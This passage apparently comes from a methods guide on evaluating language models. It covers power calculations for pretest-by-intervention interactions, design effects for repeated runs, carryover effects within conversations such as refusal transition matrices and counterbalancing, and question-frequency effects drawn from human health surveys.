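The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the evaluator needs four times as many runs to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect one half that size. Gelman considers half a reasonable default, as when an intervention has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, but he stresses that this is an assumption. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect and detecting it requires no extra runs.

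In the invented file-management example, the rule reduced unsafe actions by 12 points in pretested agents and by 6 points in untested ones. The table gives the total number of independent runs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. To have that chance, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | True size | Groups | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
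| Effect of the rule after a pretest | 12 points | Two | 220 |
| Average effect of the rule | 9 points | Four | 470 |
| Effect of the rule without a pretest | 6 points | Two | 1,220 |
| Interaction | 6 points | Four | 4,220 |

The last two rows matter most for planning. Finding out whether the rule works in untested agents takes less than a third as many runs as finding out whether the pretest changed the rule's effect.

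An experiment just large enough to detect the average effect will usually be much too small to detect the interaction. Gelman calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Interactions that do reach significance in such an experiment will be exaggerated, on average to more than three times their true size. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if the original two-group study had 100 participants, a four-group study needs 800 to show that the effect shrinks by 70% under some condition.

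Few four-group studies with people come close to such numbers. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* ended with 107 students, with 25 to 29 in each group. With groups of that size, the interaction would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation and the Cognitive Acceleration* had nine pupils in the group that received both the pretest and the programme. *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* took *p*-values between 0.40 and 0.64 as confirmation that its pretest had not sensitized anyone, but a small study would often produce such values even if the pretest had sensitized people.

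Detecting an interaction of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 35,000 people, whereas detecting an intervention effect of 0.25 takes about 500. Few health researchers could justify a trial of 35,000, so it makes sense that the MERIT guidance recommends four groups only rarely. Because such large samples are needed, the shortage of significant interactions in studies of people is also weak evidence that interactions are rare.

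### Why repeated runs count for less

Running a language model 4,000 times is much easier than recruiting 4,000 people for a psychology study. But the calculations above apply only to independent runs, and repeated runs of the same item are not independent. If a model nearly always refuses a particular request, the tenth refusal adds little information about how it handles other requests.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same item. Suppose the evaluator runs each item *m* times. Averaging those runs divides the second part of the variance by *m* but leaves the first part unchanged, so the variance of one item's average is

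σ² × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/*m*] = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC].

If the runs were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*m*. Correlation between runs multiplies this variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. This factor is called the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

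Even a modest correlation among runs of the same item greatly reduces the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with an ICC of 0.1 and 25 runs per item, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of runs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured an ICC of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

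The correlation also limits how much an evaluator can learn by running the same items again. However large *m* is, the runs of one item are worth at most 1/ICC independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found an ICC between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and even at the lowest correlation, a thousand ratings would be worth only about two.

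Evaluators who ignore this will report intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, avoids the mistake by averaging each scenario's runs before further analysis. Treating all 6,750 runs of a model as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The problem seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

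For a four-group experiment, the evaluator needs the ICC of the interaction. This usually differs from the ICC of the raw answers, because pairing removes any difference between items that is the same in all four conditions. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models on shared prompts, where a correction based on the raw answers would go in the wrong direction. To estimate the interaction's ICC, the evaluator should run each item once in every condition, calculate the interaction from those four results, repeat this several times, and measure how much the values differ between items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) similarly applies the design effect to paired differences between two conditions. If the pretest changed the intervention's effect by the same amount on every item, the ICC would be zero and repeated runs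 would be as useful as new items.

Suppose instead that this ICC is 0.3 and the evaluator has 40 tasks. Ten repetitions of each task give 400 sets of four runs, which carry as much information as about 108 independent sets. With a hundred repetitions of each, the 4,000 sets are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, so ten times as many runs provide only 20% more information. Running one set on each of 400 different tasks would give the full 400 independent sets.

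This limit applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. If an agent will carry out the same 40 tasks every day in deployment, the evaluator needs repeated runs of those tasks.

### When to add the untested groups

Untested groups add expense to trials with people, but with a language model the pretest is often the added expense, because a fresh session with memory turned off usually costs less than one that already contains twenty questions. At one cent per run, the 1,220 runs in the table that test the rule without a pretest cost about $12, and the 4,220 runs for the interaction cost about $42. If each run is a long agent task that costs $5, the totals rise to $6,100 and $21,100.

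When an evaluator already has a result from pretested copies and the system will reach its users untested, there are two good reasons not to run the extra groups. The first applies if the evaluator deleted the conversation, memory and files between the pretest and the posttest, and the provider did not train on them. Nothing from the pretest could then have affected the posttest, so the pretested copies were equivalent to untested ones.

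The other argument is that no plausible interaction would change the decision. Suppose a company would adopt the file rule if it prevented at least three unsafe actions in every hundred runs. After a pretest the rule prevents 12, so adopting it would be a mistake only if more than nine of those 12 depended on the pretest. If the rule had prevented four, adopting it would be a mistake if more than one depended on the pretest. Nobody yet knows how large interactions in language models usually are, so an evaluator should rely on this argument only when the margin is wide.

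In all other cases the evaluator should add the two untested groups and make them large enough to measure the intervention's effect without a pretest. The company needs to know that effect, and measuring it takes far fewer runs than measuring the interaction. Doing enough runs to measure the interaction makes sense only when the interaction is itself the question, for example when a laboratory has years of results from pretested models and wants to know whether it can still rely on them.

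A shortage of items is harder to overcome than a shortage of money. Experts may need days to write one realistic agent task, and paraphrasing an old task does not produce an independent new one. Suppose the interaction varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with enough runs per task to eliminate chance differences between runs, 40 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were at least 9 points. The same chance of detecting a 6-point interaction would take about 90 tasks. The same limit applies to *GYROval*, which has 225 scenarios, because detecting a difference of 0.03 typically takes about 1,000 items, according to the power calculations in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

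Adding untested groups does not require more items, since the evaluator can restore a snapshot and give every group the same posttest. But the pretest uses up items. An evaluator with 40 questions who uses 20 in the pretest has only 20 left for the posttest, whereas untested groups can answer all 40. The evaluator can recover some of this loss by swapping the two halves in a second set of runs, so that every question appears in a posttest. If there are still too few questions to measure the interaction, the evaluator can report the effect in untested copies with its interval, and say that how much a pretest would change it could not be determined from the experiment.

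## Checking whether earlier answers change later ones in a conversation

When an evaluator asks several posttest questions in one conversation, the earlier ones can change the answers to the later ones. Comparing the results with those of a group that skipped the pretest doesn't detect this, because that comparison only shows whether the pretest changed the posttest results.

Question order also changes answers in polls of people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997. Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then asked the same about Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first. The share who called Clinton honest and trustworthy was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, it was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came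 second. Gore therefore led by 18 points on the first question people answered, but by only 3 points on the second.

A language model calculates the probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including its own earlier replies. Random variation in one answer can therefore affect the next. Suppose a model refuses one request in half of all runs, and refuses the following request 90% of the time after a refusal but 60% of the time otherwise. It then refuses the second request in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of runs. If it would refuse the same request 65% of the time in a new conversation, a test that always asks it second overstates the new-conversation rate by 10 percentage points.

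### The conversations to compare

To look for carryover, the evaluator puts the same item after different histories. The table uses a test of refusals with ten earlier requests.

| What comes before the item | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the model responds in a fresh session |
| Ten requests, with nine refusals or only one | Whether the direction of the earlier answers matters |
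| Ten requests, with five refusals | Whether answering similar requests matters at all, compared with a fresh session |
| The rest of the test, in several orders | How much carryover there is in the test as the evaluator will run it |

For the skewed and balanced histories, the evaluator writes the earlier replies into the conversation as if the model had given them. Both skewed histories should contain the same ten requests, so that only the replies differ. If the history with nine refusals also contains more dangerous requests, the evaluator can't tell whether the refusals or the requests changed the next answer. A drawback of inserting replies is that the model may almost never give some of them on its own. In the last row, the model generates its own answers, so that comparison shows what happens in practice but less about why.

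A model's earlier answers can change its later ones even when its answers are consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item personality questionnaire to seven models, all now old, both with each item asked alone and with all the items in one session. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs to 12% of the items when it answered each one alone, and to 70% when it answered them in one session. But its personality scores in the shared session also differed considerably from those it got when each item was asked alone.

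### Changing one earlier answer

The cleanest of the recent experiments, reported in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changes a single token between two versions of a conversation. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 0.5 billion and about 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as chess. Pairing the questions in both orders gave 30 pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total. A conversation might first ask whether chess is a sport, with either "Yes" or "No" inserted as the model's answer, and then ask whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer must come from the inserted token.

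Armstrong calls the difference the *coupling* and measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "No".

Suppose the second answer is "yes" with 80% probability after a first answer of "Yes" and 60% after "No". The coupling is log(80/20) − log(60/40) ≈ 0.98, and a positive value means the first answer shifted the second toward the same answer. But log-odds can make a trivial change look large. If the two probabilities are 99.9% and 99.8%, the coupling is still 0.69, although the model will say "yes" almost every time in both cases.

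The paper also gives the changes in probability, which are easier to interpret. Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a first "yes" usually made a second "yes" less likely. A coupling shows that the first answer had an influence, which is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a person who has just said that chess is a sport might reasonably hesitate to call it mainly a hobby.

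Armstrong then looked for the influence inside the models. As a model processes each token, it builds an internal state, a long list of numbers. For each question, he subtracted the state at the answer "No" from the state at the answer "Yes", then averaged the differences over many questions to get one shared direction. He removed that direction in the layers where later tokens pick up information about the answer, by fixing every state's component along it at a typical value. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left between 75% and 106% of the coupling.

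This suggests that most of the influence passes through one general signal about having answered "yes" or "no", and much less through anything specific to chess or sport. But the signal also affects answers to questions asked alone. Removing the direction reversed 22% to 40% of those answers in three of the 19 instruction-tuned models, even after Armstrong refined the method to do less damage to the model's general abilities. Fresh sessions are therefore a better way to get answers free of carryover, and they don't require access to a model's internal states.

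When the system prompt told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling, compared with 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant. So if an evaluator compares two system prompts by asking all the questions in one conversation under each, the difference in scores will include a change in carryover, which doesn't affect the reply to a user's opening message. The experiment used short questions with inserted answers, so it doesn't show how large this problem is for refusals or longer replies.

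### Histories that lean one way

*AMEL* describes a larger version of the check, with 12 models and about 84,000 responses. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They saw each of 63 test items alone and after three kinds of history, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The study reports that history shifted answers toward "no" by about five percentage points on average.

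The study scores that shift as the change in how often the model gives a target answer, compared with when it is given the item alone. The target is "no" after the mostly-"no" and balanced histories but "yes" after the mostly-"yes" history. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means the model said "no" less often, although the paper describes it as a push toward "no". The next table converts all three scores to changes in "yes" answers.

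| History | Reported score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

By the study's own formula, all three histories made the models more lenient. Other results in the paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of approving code rose after both kinds of skewed history. It also approved five forum comments in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history, though it had rejected them every time when it judged them alone. The five-point figure is an average of the three reported scores, (−0.113 − 0.101 + 0.053)/3 ≈ −0.054, so it mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes". If all three scores are measured as changes toward "yes", the average is about nine points.

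In the converted figures, the balance of earlier answers mattered little compared with the presence of a history. Relative to the balanced history, the mostly-"no" history raised the "yes" rate by about 1 point and the mostly-"yes" history lowered it by about 5, so the models moved slightly away from their earlier answers. This may be a contrast effect, in which mediocre code looks better after several terrible examples. The study can't separate a contrast effect from the effect of the answers themselves, because the inserted answers were all correct, so a mostly-"no" history contained mostly bad items.

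Models' answers shifted more on items they were uncertain about. The average score was −0.041 for items that a model had answered the same way in all ten fresh runs, compared with −0.135 for the items on which it was most uncertain. The study also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift in either direction, but some of that correlation is due to chance. Two sets of ten runs on an item with a 50% chance of "yes" will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed. The average scores are better evidence because chance differences in opposite directions cancel.

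Missing data could account for much of the overall result. The software that sorted replies into "yes" and "no" could not classify 7% of them, and the share was higher for items asked alone than for items with a conversation history. The study's average shift is 0.17 standard deviations. It would be 0.025 if every unclassified reply had been the one that most weakens the result, and 0.32 if every one had been the one that most strengthens it. The lower figure would not be statistically significant after the study's correction for running 22 tests. The researcher considers both extremes unlikely, and they probably are, but the size of the effect is much less certain than a reader might expect from 84,000 responses.

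In the single-conversation run described earlier, which went from clearly good items to clearly bad ones, the average shift compared with fresh sessions was −0.015, which was not significant. When the researcher alternated good and bad items, the rate of "no" answers no longer climbed, but the average shift was −0.116. A flat trend within a conversation therefore doesn't prove that the answers match those from fresh sessions. These results don't show that sorting is better, because opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the sorted run.

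### When similar answers come in runs

Simhi and colleagues arranged the refusal rates mentioned earlier in a *transition matrix*, a table of the probability of each behaviour given the previous one. This is the matrix for SORRY-Bench, one of their two sets of requests, averaged over their three models.

| Previous reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
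| Not a refusal | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the previous reply made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the diagonal entries would add up to 1. Here their sum, called the *trace*, is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The amount above 1 equals the gap between the two refusal rates, 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57.

The matrix also predicts how quickly one reply's influence fades. After a refusal, the chance that the model refuses two turns later is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.84. After any other reply, it is 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.52. The gap between the two therefore shrinks from 0.57 after one turn to about 0.32, or 0.57², after two. After *k* turns it is 0.57ᵏ, which is 0.19 after three turns and 0.06 after five.

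However, this calculation treats the whole gap as influence, and the trace can be high just because neighbouring requests are similar. For example, a model might refuse every request about weapons and answer every request about diets, whatever came earlier. If it receives ten weapons requests and then ten diet requests, nine of the ten replies that follow a refusal are refusals, and all nine that follow an answer are answers. The trace is then 1.9, even though no reply influenced another.

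In Simhi and colleagues' fixed-question test, the trace was only about 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and about 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, down from 1.59. Unlike Armstrong, they did not randomise the previous behaviour, so the conversations before a refusal may have differed in other ways from those before an answer.

When the researchers shuffled the requests, the traces were 1.09 and 1.04. Changing the subject may weaken carryover, as the researchers concluded, but shuffling also separates similar requests, so the trace would have fallen even if carryover had stayed the same. The same doubt applies to the other behaviours they measured in similarity-ordered conversations, where the traces were 1.12 and 1.13 for factual errors and 1.14 and 1.33 for the tendency to agree with the user.

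### Whether filler turns remove the influence

If influence fades as quickly as the matrix suggests, an evaluator could put five unrelated turns between test items instead of starting a new session for each one. At the fixed-question figure of 0.17, even two turns would reduce the gap to about 3 percentage points.

A test in *AMEL* seems to contradict the idea that earlier turns lose influence with distance. The researcher put five "no"-leaning turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout, and then asked two models to review code. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, so position appeared not to matter. If influence faded, the turns at the start should have had almost no effect.

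But the other 45 turns were also judgments, split evenly between "yes" and "no". In the main experiment, 50 balanced turns without the five leaning ones gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. The five turns seem to have added almost nothing to the effect wherever they were placed, so the test could not have detected an effect of their position, and it remains unclear whether the influence of earlier answers fades.

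The matrix is also an unreliable guide to filler. It assumes that an old reply affects the next one only through the replies in between, but a language model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back still improved their predictions after they had accounted for more recent turns. The matrix also describes turns in which the model responds to similar requests, not filler that the evaluator wrote.

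In the one direct test of unrelated filler, *AMEL* replaced the 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, and Llama 3.2 3B's from −0.45 to −0.18. Llama's shift clearly remained. GPT-4.1 Nano's was no longer significant, but with only 21 items the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.03, so a considerable shift is still possible.

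Unrelated filler is therefore a useful control. If an item gets the same answer after 50 factual questions as it does alone, but a different one after 50 judgments, something about the judgments caused the change, not the length of the conversation. Balanced judgments do not work as neutral filler, since in this study they changed the answers about as much as a one-sided history did. No one has shown that filler placed after a series of judgments cancels their effect. In this experiment, the factual questions replaced the judgments instead of following them. An evaluator who needs the answer a new user would get has to start a new session.

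### Counterbalancing and its limits

Sometimes the items have to share a conversation, for example when the evaluator is studying how a model behaves during a long session. *Counterbalancing* then prevents the order from giving particular items an advantage. A *Latin square* uses as many orders as there are items and places each item once in every position. The following square is for four items.

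| Conversation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each item also comes immediately after every other item exactly once. A simpler square that rotates the order (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) lacks this property. B immediately follows A in three of the four orders, so any effect A has on the next answer falls mostly on B. The evaluator should run each order several times. In a long test, the evaluator can instead use a new random order for each run.

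Counterbalancing spreads carryover evenly over the items but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model refuses each of the four requests 60% of the time when that request comes first and 80% of the time in any later position. Each request is then refused 75% of the time on average. The comparison between requests is fair, but the average is 15 points higher than the refusal rate for a user's first message. Only the first column of the square contains answers from a fresh session, and in a test of 20 items that column holds one answer in 20.

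The error can be larger when the evaluator is measuring an intervention. Suppose a new instruction raises the refusal rate to 80% in first position and 84% in later ones. The average with the instruction is (80 + 3 × 84)/4 = 83%, so the counterbalanced test shows an improvement of 8 points over the original 75%. The improvement for a first message is 20 points. Using the same square with and without the instruction does not remove this error, because the instruction also changes the carryover. The evaluator can detect the change by reporting the effect separately for each position.

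The square also balances only which item comes immediately before each one. The first two items in a conversation may together affect the third in a way that neither would alone. Four conversations are not enough to detect this, because they cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four items.

### Answers that are too certain to shift

A check for carryover can also fail because the model is nearly certain of every answer. Kang ran into this problem while testing whether a language model follows a regularity found in human surveys. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who say yes to one and no to the other is usually about the same in either order, even if the order changes how many say yes to each question. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the shares were 22.1% and 22.5%. This rule, called the *QQ equality*, held approximately in 72 sets of survey and laboratory data.

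Kang tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling changed direction with its system prompt in Armstrong's experiment. He asked each pair of questions in both orders. For each order, he inserted each possible first answer in turn, recorded the model's probabilities for the second answer, and weighted the results by how likely the model was to give that first answer. This weighting avoids the main weakness of inserted answers, because replies the model would almost never give barely affect the result.

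Kang called a pair *saturated* if the model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer in over half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs met this definition. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent, seven of eight pairs were still saturated. A public that is 60% in favour can shift to 55%, but a model that puts 99.9% of its probability on one answer will usually either keep that answer or reverse it completely. In one of Kang's pairs, asking a question second instead of first changed the probability of "yes" by 99 percentage points, while in another, neither answer's probability changed by even a tenth of a point. Because the answers were so saturated, he could not tell what kind of process had produced the order effects.

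The answer labels also affected the results. In 13 of the pairs the model had to reply "A" or "B", and Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping which letter stood for which option. In four of the 13, the swap changed whether the QQ equality held. Evaluators who use lettered options should therefore counterbalance the letters as well as the order of the questions, because a preference for one letter could be mistaken for an order effect. Kang tested only one small model, so other models may be less sensitive to labels and less saturated.

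Saturated items are common. In about two-thirds of Armstrong's test pairs for instruction-tuned models, the model would have answered the second question with at least 99% certainty if asked alone. An evaluator who checks for carryover only on such items may see no change and wrongly conclude that borderline requests are unaffected too. It is better to run every item alone several times first and include items whose answers vary. The comparison should then use a new set of fresh-session runs, because some items will have looked uncertain only by chance. If the evaluator reuses the runs that selected those items, their return to their usual answers could look like carryover.

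## Choosing how many probes to give and how often

An evaluator who can't give every question its own session can try to limit carryover by asking fewer questions, spacing them out or putting fewer in each prompt. These choices are separate, since an evaluator can send the same twenty questions in one message, in twenty consecutive messages or one a day for twenty days. The model's answer to the next question may depend on which schedule was used.

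The *number* of probes is how many the system has answered before the item the evaluator cares about. *Spacing* is what comes between one probe and the next. For people, this is mainly time, during which they can forget things or change their habits. A language model responds only to the text it receives, so within a conversation spacing means the turns between probes. Between sessions, a gap matters only if something else changes during it, such as stored memory, files or the model itself. *Grouping* is how many probes share a prompt.

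### Varying each one separately

The table shows one way to separate the three. The evaluator runs every condition from the same snapshot and ends each with the same posttest item.

| Condition | Earlier probes | Probes per prompt | Filler turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes | 0 | – | 0 |
| One probe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five in a row | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Twenty in a row | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Twenty together | 20 | 20 | 0 |
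| Twenty spread out | 20 | 1 | 76, four in each gap |
| Twenty in a row after filler | 20 | 1 | 76, all before the first probe |

The first four rows show the effect of the number of probes. Comparing "twenty together" with "twenty in a row" shows the effect of grouping, because the model sees all twenty questions before answering any in the first case but answers each question before getting the next in the second. The last two rows show the effect of spacing. They contain the same probes and filler, so the conversations are the same length. If the evaluator compared "twenty spread out" with plain "twenty in a row" instead, any difference could come from the 76 extra turns.

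This isn't a full factorial design, because spacing and grouping can't vary when there are no earlier probes or only one. The evaluator should therefore choose the comparisons in advance. To test whether the schedule changes an intervention's effect, the evaluator runs each condition with and without the intervention and calculates how much the effect differs between conditions, as in the four-group design. Few evaluators will need all seven rows. Someone choosing between weekly and daily checks of the same agent needs only those two schedules and an unexposed control.

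With a language model, the evaluator can also collect many answers without giving many probes in any one conversation. Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests that open a conversation and 65% of those that come later, and the evaluator wants the first figure. One request in each of 100 conversations gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Twenty requests in each of 100 conversations give 2,000 answers and, if the answers are otherwise independent, a standard error of 1.1 points. But the expected refusal rate across those answers is 64.75%, almost 5 points too high, so the typical error is about the same as with 100 answers. One request in each of 2,000 conversations would also give a standard error of 1.1 points, but without the bias.

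### What frequent surveys do to people

Survey researchers can't ask each question of a new person, so they have had to study the frequency of questioning directly. Much of the evidence concerns childhood diarrhoea, which researchers often measure by asking parents.

Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, ran five field studies in which they randomly chose whom to survey, then measured what people did without relying on self-reports. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products and enrolment in health insurance, but had no detectable effect on borrowing. According to *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, a World Bank economist's commentary on the paper published by Development Impact, surveyed households in the Philippines experiment were 25% more likely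 to take up insurance, even when the offer came months later. At most six of the survey's hundreds of questions concerned insurance. Zwane and colleagues suggest that a survey reminds people of something they had neglected.

In the Kenyan part of the research, a study of whether sealing off natural springs from surface water would reduce diarrhoea randomly assigned households to interviews every two weeks or every six months. According to Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane (2010), in *Providing Safe Water*, mothers interviewed every two weeks reported 7% to 15% less child diarrhoea than those interviewed every six months, although the question covered the same recall period. Tests also found chlorine in more of the frequently interviewed households' water. The difference in reported diarrhoea is large for an effect of interviewing, since Ahuja and colleagues estimated that spring protection itself reduced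 reported diarrhoea by about 25%.

The interviews also biased the estimated effect of protecting the springs, by enough to change the conclusion about whether protection worked. Protection removed about two-thirds of the contamination at the spring but only a quarter of the contamination in water stored at home. A plausible explanation for the bias is that a family that has started adding chlorine gets cleaner water from any spring, which leaves less disease for protection to prevent. Frequent interviews could therefore make protection look less useful than it would be for families who aren't interviewed.

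A text-message trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, seems to show the reverse. In *Effectiveness of SMS messaging for diarrhoea measurement*, Rego, Watson and colleagues (2020) sent questions to 141 carers of young children over eight two-week rounds. They varied whether the messages came daily or fortnightly, whether the survey had one question or three, and whether carers received a small payment for completing it. Each carer received all eight combinations in a random order. When asked daily, carers reported diarrhoea in 51.2% of rounds, compared with 21.9% when asked fortnightly. The adjusted difference was 29.9 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 36.9).

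But the daily message asked about the past 24 hours and the fortnightly one about the past 14 days, so the trial changed the recall period along with the frequency. Rego and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. People may forget a mild illness from twelve days ago.

The scoring could also have contributed. A round counted as diarrhoea if the carer reported loose or watery stools at any time during it, so carers had up to fourteen chances to report it under daily questioning and one under fortnightly questioning. If a carer wrongly reported a loose stool on 2% of days, about 25% of healthy fortnights would count as ill (1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25).

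The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that record whether a model *ever* fails. If a model fails 2% of probes, independently of one another, it will fail at least once in 2% of one-probe sessions and 25% of fourteen-probe sessions. An evaluator who adds probes and sees more sessions with a failure should check whether the failure rate per probe also rose before concluding that the testing changed the model.

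In the trial, sending three questions instead of one lowered the response rate by 7 points but left the reported diarrhoea rate unchanged (interval −6.0 to 5.9 points). The extra questions appeared only after a carer had reported loose stools, so carers could have avoided them by reporting none, but there is no sign that many did.

### How frequency can raise and lower the same figure

The Kenyan and Tanzanian results are compatible because asking questions more often can affect the reported rate in several ways. It can change behaviour, as when families start treating their water. It can also change what people report without changing their health, if they get tired of the questions or embarrassed at giving the same answer again. Both effects probably lower the reported rate. But if the frequent questions also cover a shorter recall period, people forget less and the reported rate rises.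 In Tanzania, better recall, perhaps together with the scoring rule, seems to have outweighed the other effects.

Rego, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, tried to separate the effects of questioning frequency and recall period across 288 studies. Their statistical model associated a doubling of the recall period with a 48% lower rate of diarrhoea. It also estimated a rate about four times as high (interval 2.7 to 6.5) when researchers asked only once as when they asked daily. The raw data show the first pattern but not the second. Studies that asked once averaged 6.8 episodes per child per year, those that asked daily averaged 4.7, and those that asked monthly had the highest average, 13.5. Because the studies took place in different countries and differed in many other ways, the randomised comparison in Kenya is better evidence about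 frequency, even though it is only one experiment.

The simplest way to isolate the effect of frequency is to keep the question the same. *Real-Time Social Data Collection in Rural Bangladesh* describes a phone survey that asked people to rate their drinking water over the previous seven days and randomly assigned them to answer once a week, once every 30 days or once a season. Individuals' ratings varied more when they answered more often. The paper attributes this to frequent questions picking up brief changes in water quality that would otherwise go unrecorded, but notes that extra answers could plausibly have reduced the variation instead, by making one unusual report matter less. So even when the recall period is fixed, a difference between schedules doesn't necessarily mean that the questions changed the people answering them.

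Measuring behaviour without relying on people's reports can help distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in reporting, as the chlorine tests did in Kenya. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check the files it changed instead of asking it what it did. If daily questions reduce the number of deletions the agent reports, evaluators can check the logs to see whether it deleted fewer files.

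In Tanzania, the reported diarrhoea rate also fell by 2.9 points per round, or about 20 points from the first round to the last. Rego and colleagues suggest that carers may have become more careful about hygiene, become embarrassed at repeatedly reporting illness, or included older episodes in their first answers. But everyone started at the same time. Without a group first surveyed in the final round, we can't tell whether the fall came from repeated questions or a change in the weather. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests an agent every week for two months needs some copies that are first tested in week eight.

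### A monthly survey that found a benefit

Other differences can easily confound a comparison of survey schedules, as a trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, shows. Researchers randomly divided 90 areas with more than 60,000 low-income households into three groups. One group received a cholera vaccine, another received the vaccine plus equipment and encouragement for handwashing and water chlorination, and the third received neither. *Inconsistency in Diarrhea Measurements when Assessing Intervention Impact* (Najnin, Leder and colleagues, 2019) compared two surveys of diarrhoea among children aged five and under.

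| Source | Vaccine and behaviour change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly survey, diarrhoea in last two days | 2.08% | 3.80% |
| Six-monthly census, diarrhoea in last two days | 2.44% | 2.53% |
| Hospital admissions per 1,000 person-years | 43.3 | 39.4 |

The programme had a statistically significant benefit in the monthly survey (*p* = 0.02) but not in the census (*p* = 0.78), and the researchers found no effect on hospital admissions. Repeated questioning in the monthly survey can't explain the difference, because that team drew a new random sample of 400 households each month and never interviewed the same household twice. The census team visited every household every six months, so individual households were questioned more often in the census.

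The surveys also differed in many other ways. A monthly interview took 45 to 90 minutes and included checks for soap and chlorine, while a census interview took about 15 minutes and mainly recorded births, deaths and moves. The monthly interviewers worked under researchers who had helped design and run the handwashing programme, and the census interviewers worked under those responsible for the vaccine. Both teams knew what each area had received, so the monthly team may have expected less diarrhoea where the programme was running.

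Repeated contact could still have contributed. Families in these areas live in compounds of about 20 to 25 households that share a kitchen and water source, and the monthly team sometimes returned to a compound within a week to interview another family. Neighbours may have learned what the visitors hoped to hear. The interviewers were told to ask about diarrhoea before inspecting the soap and water, but that would not have helped in a compound that had already seen an inspection.

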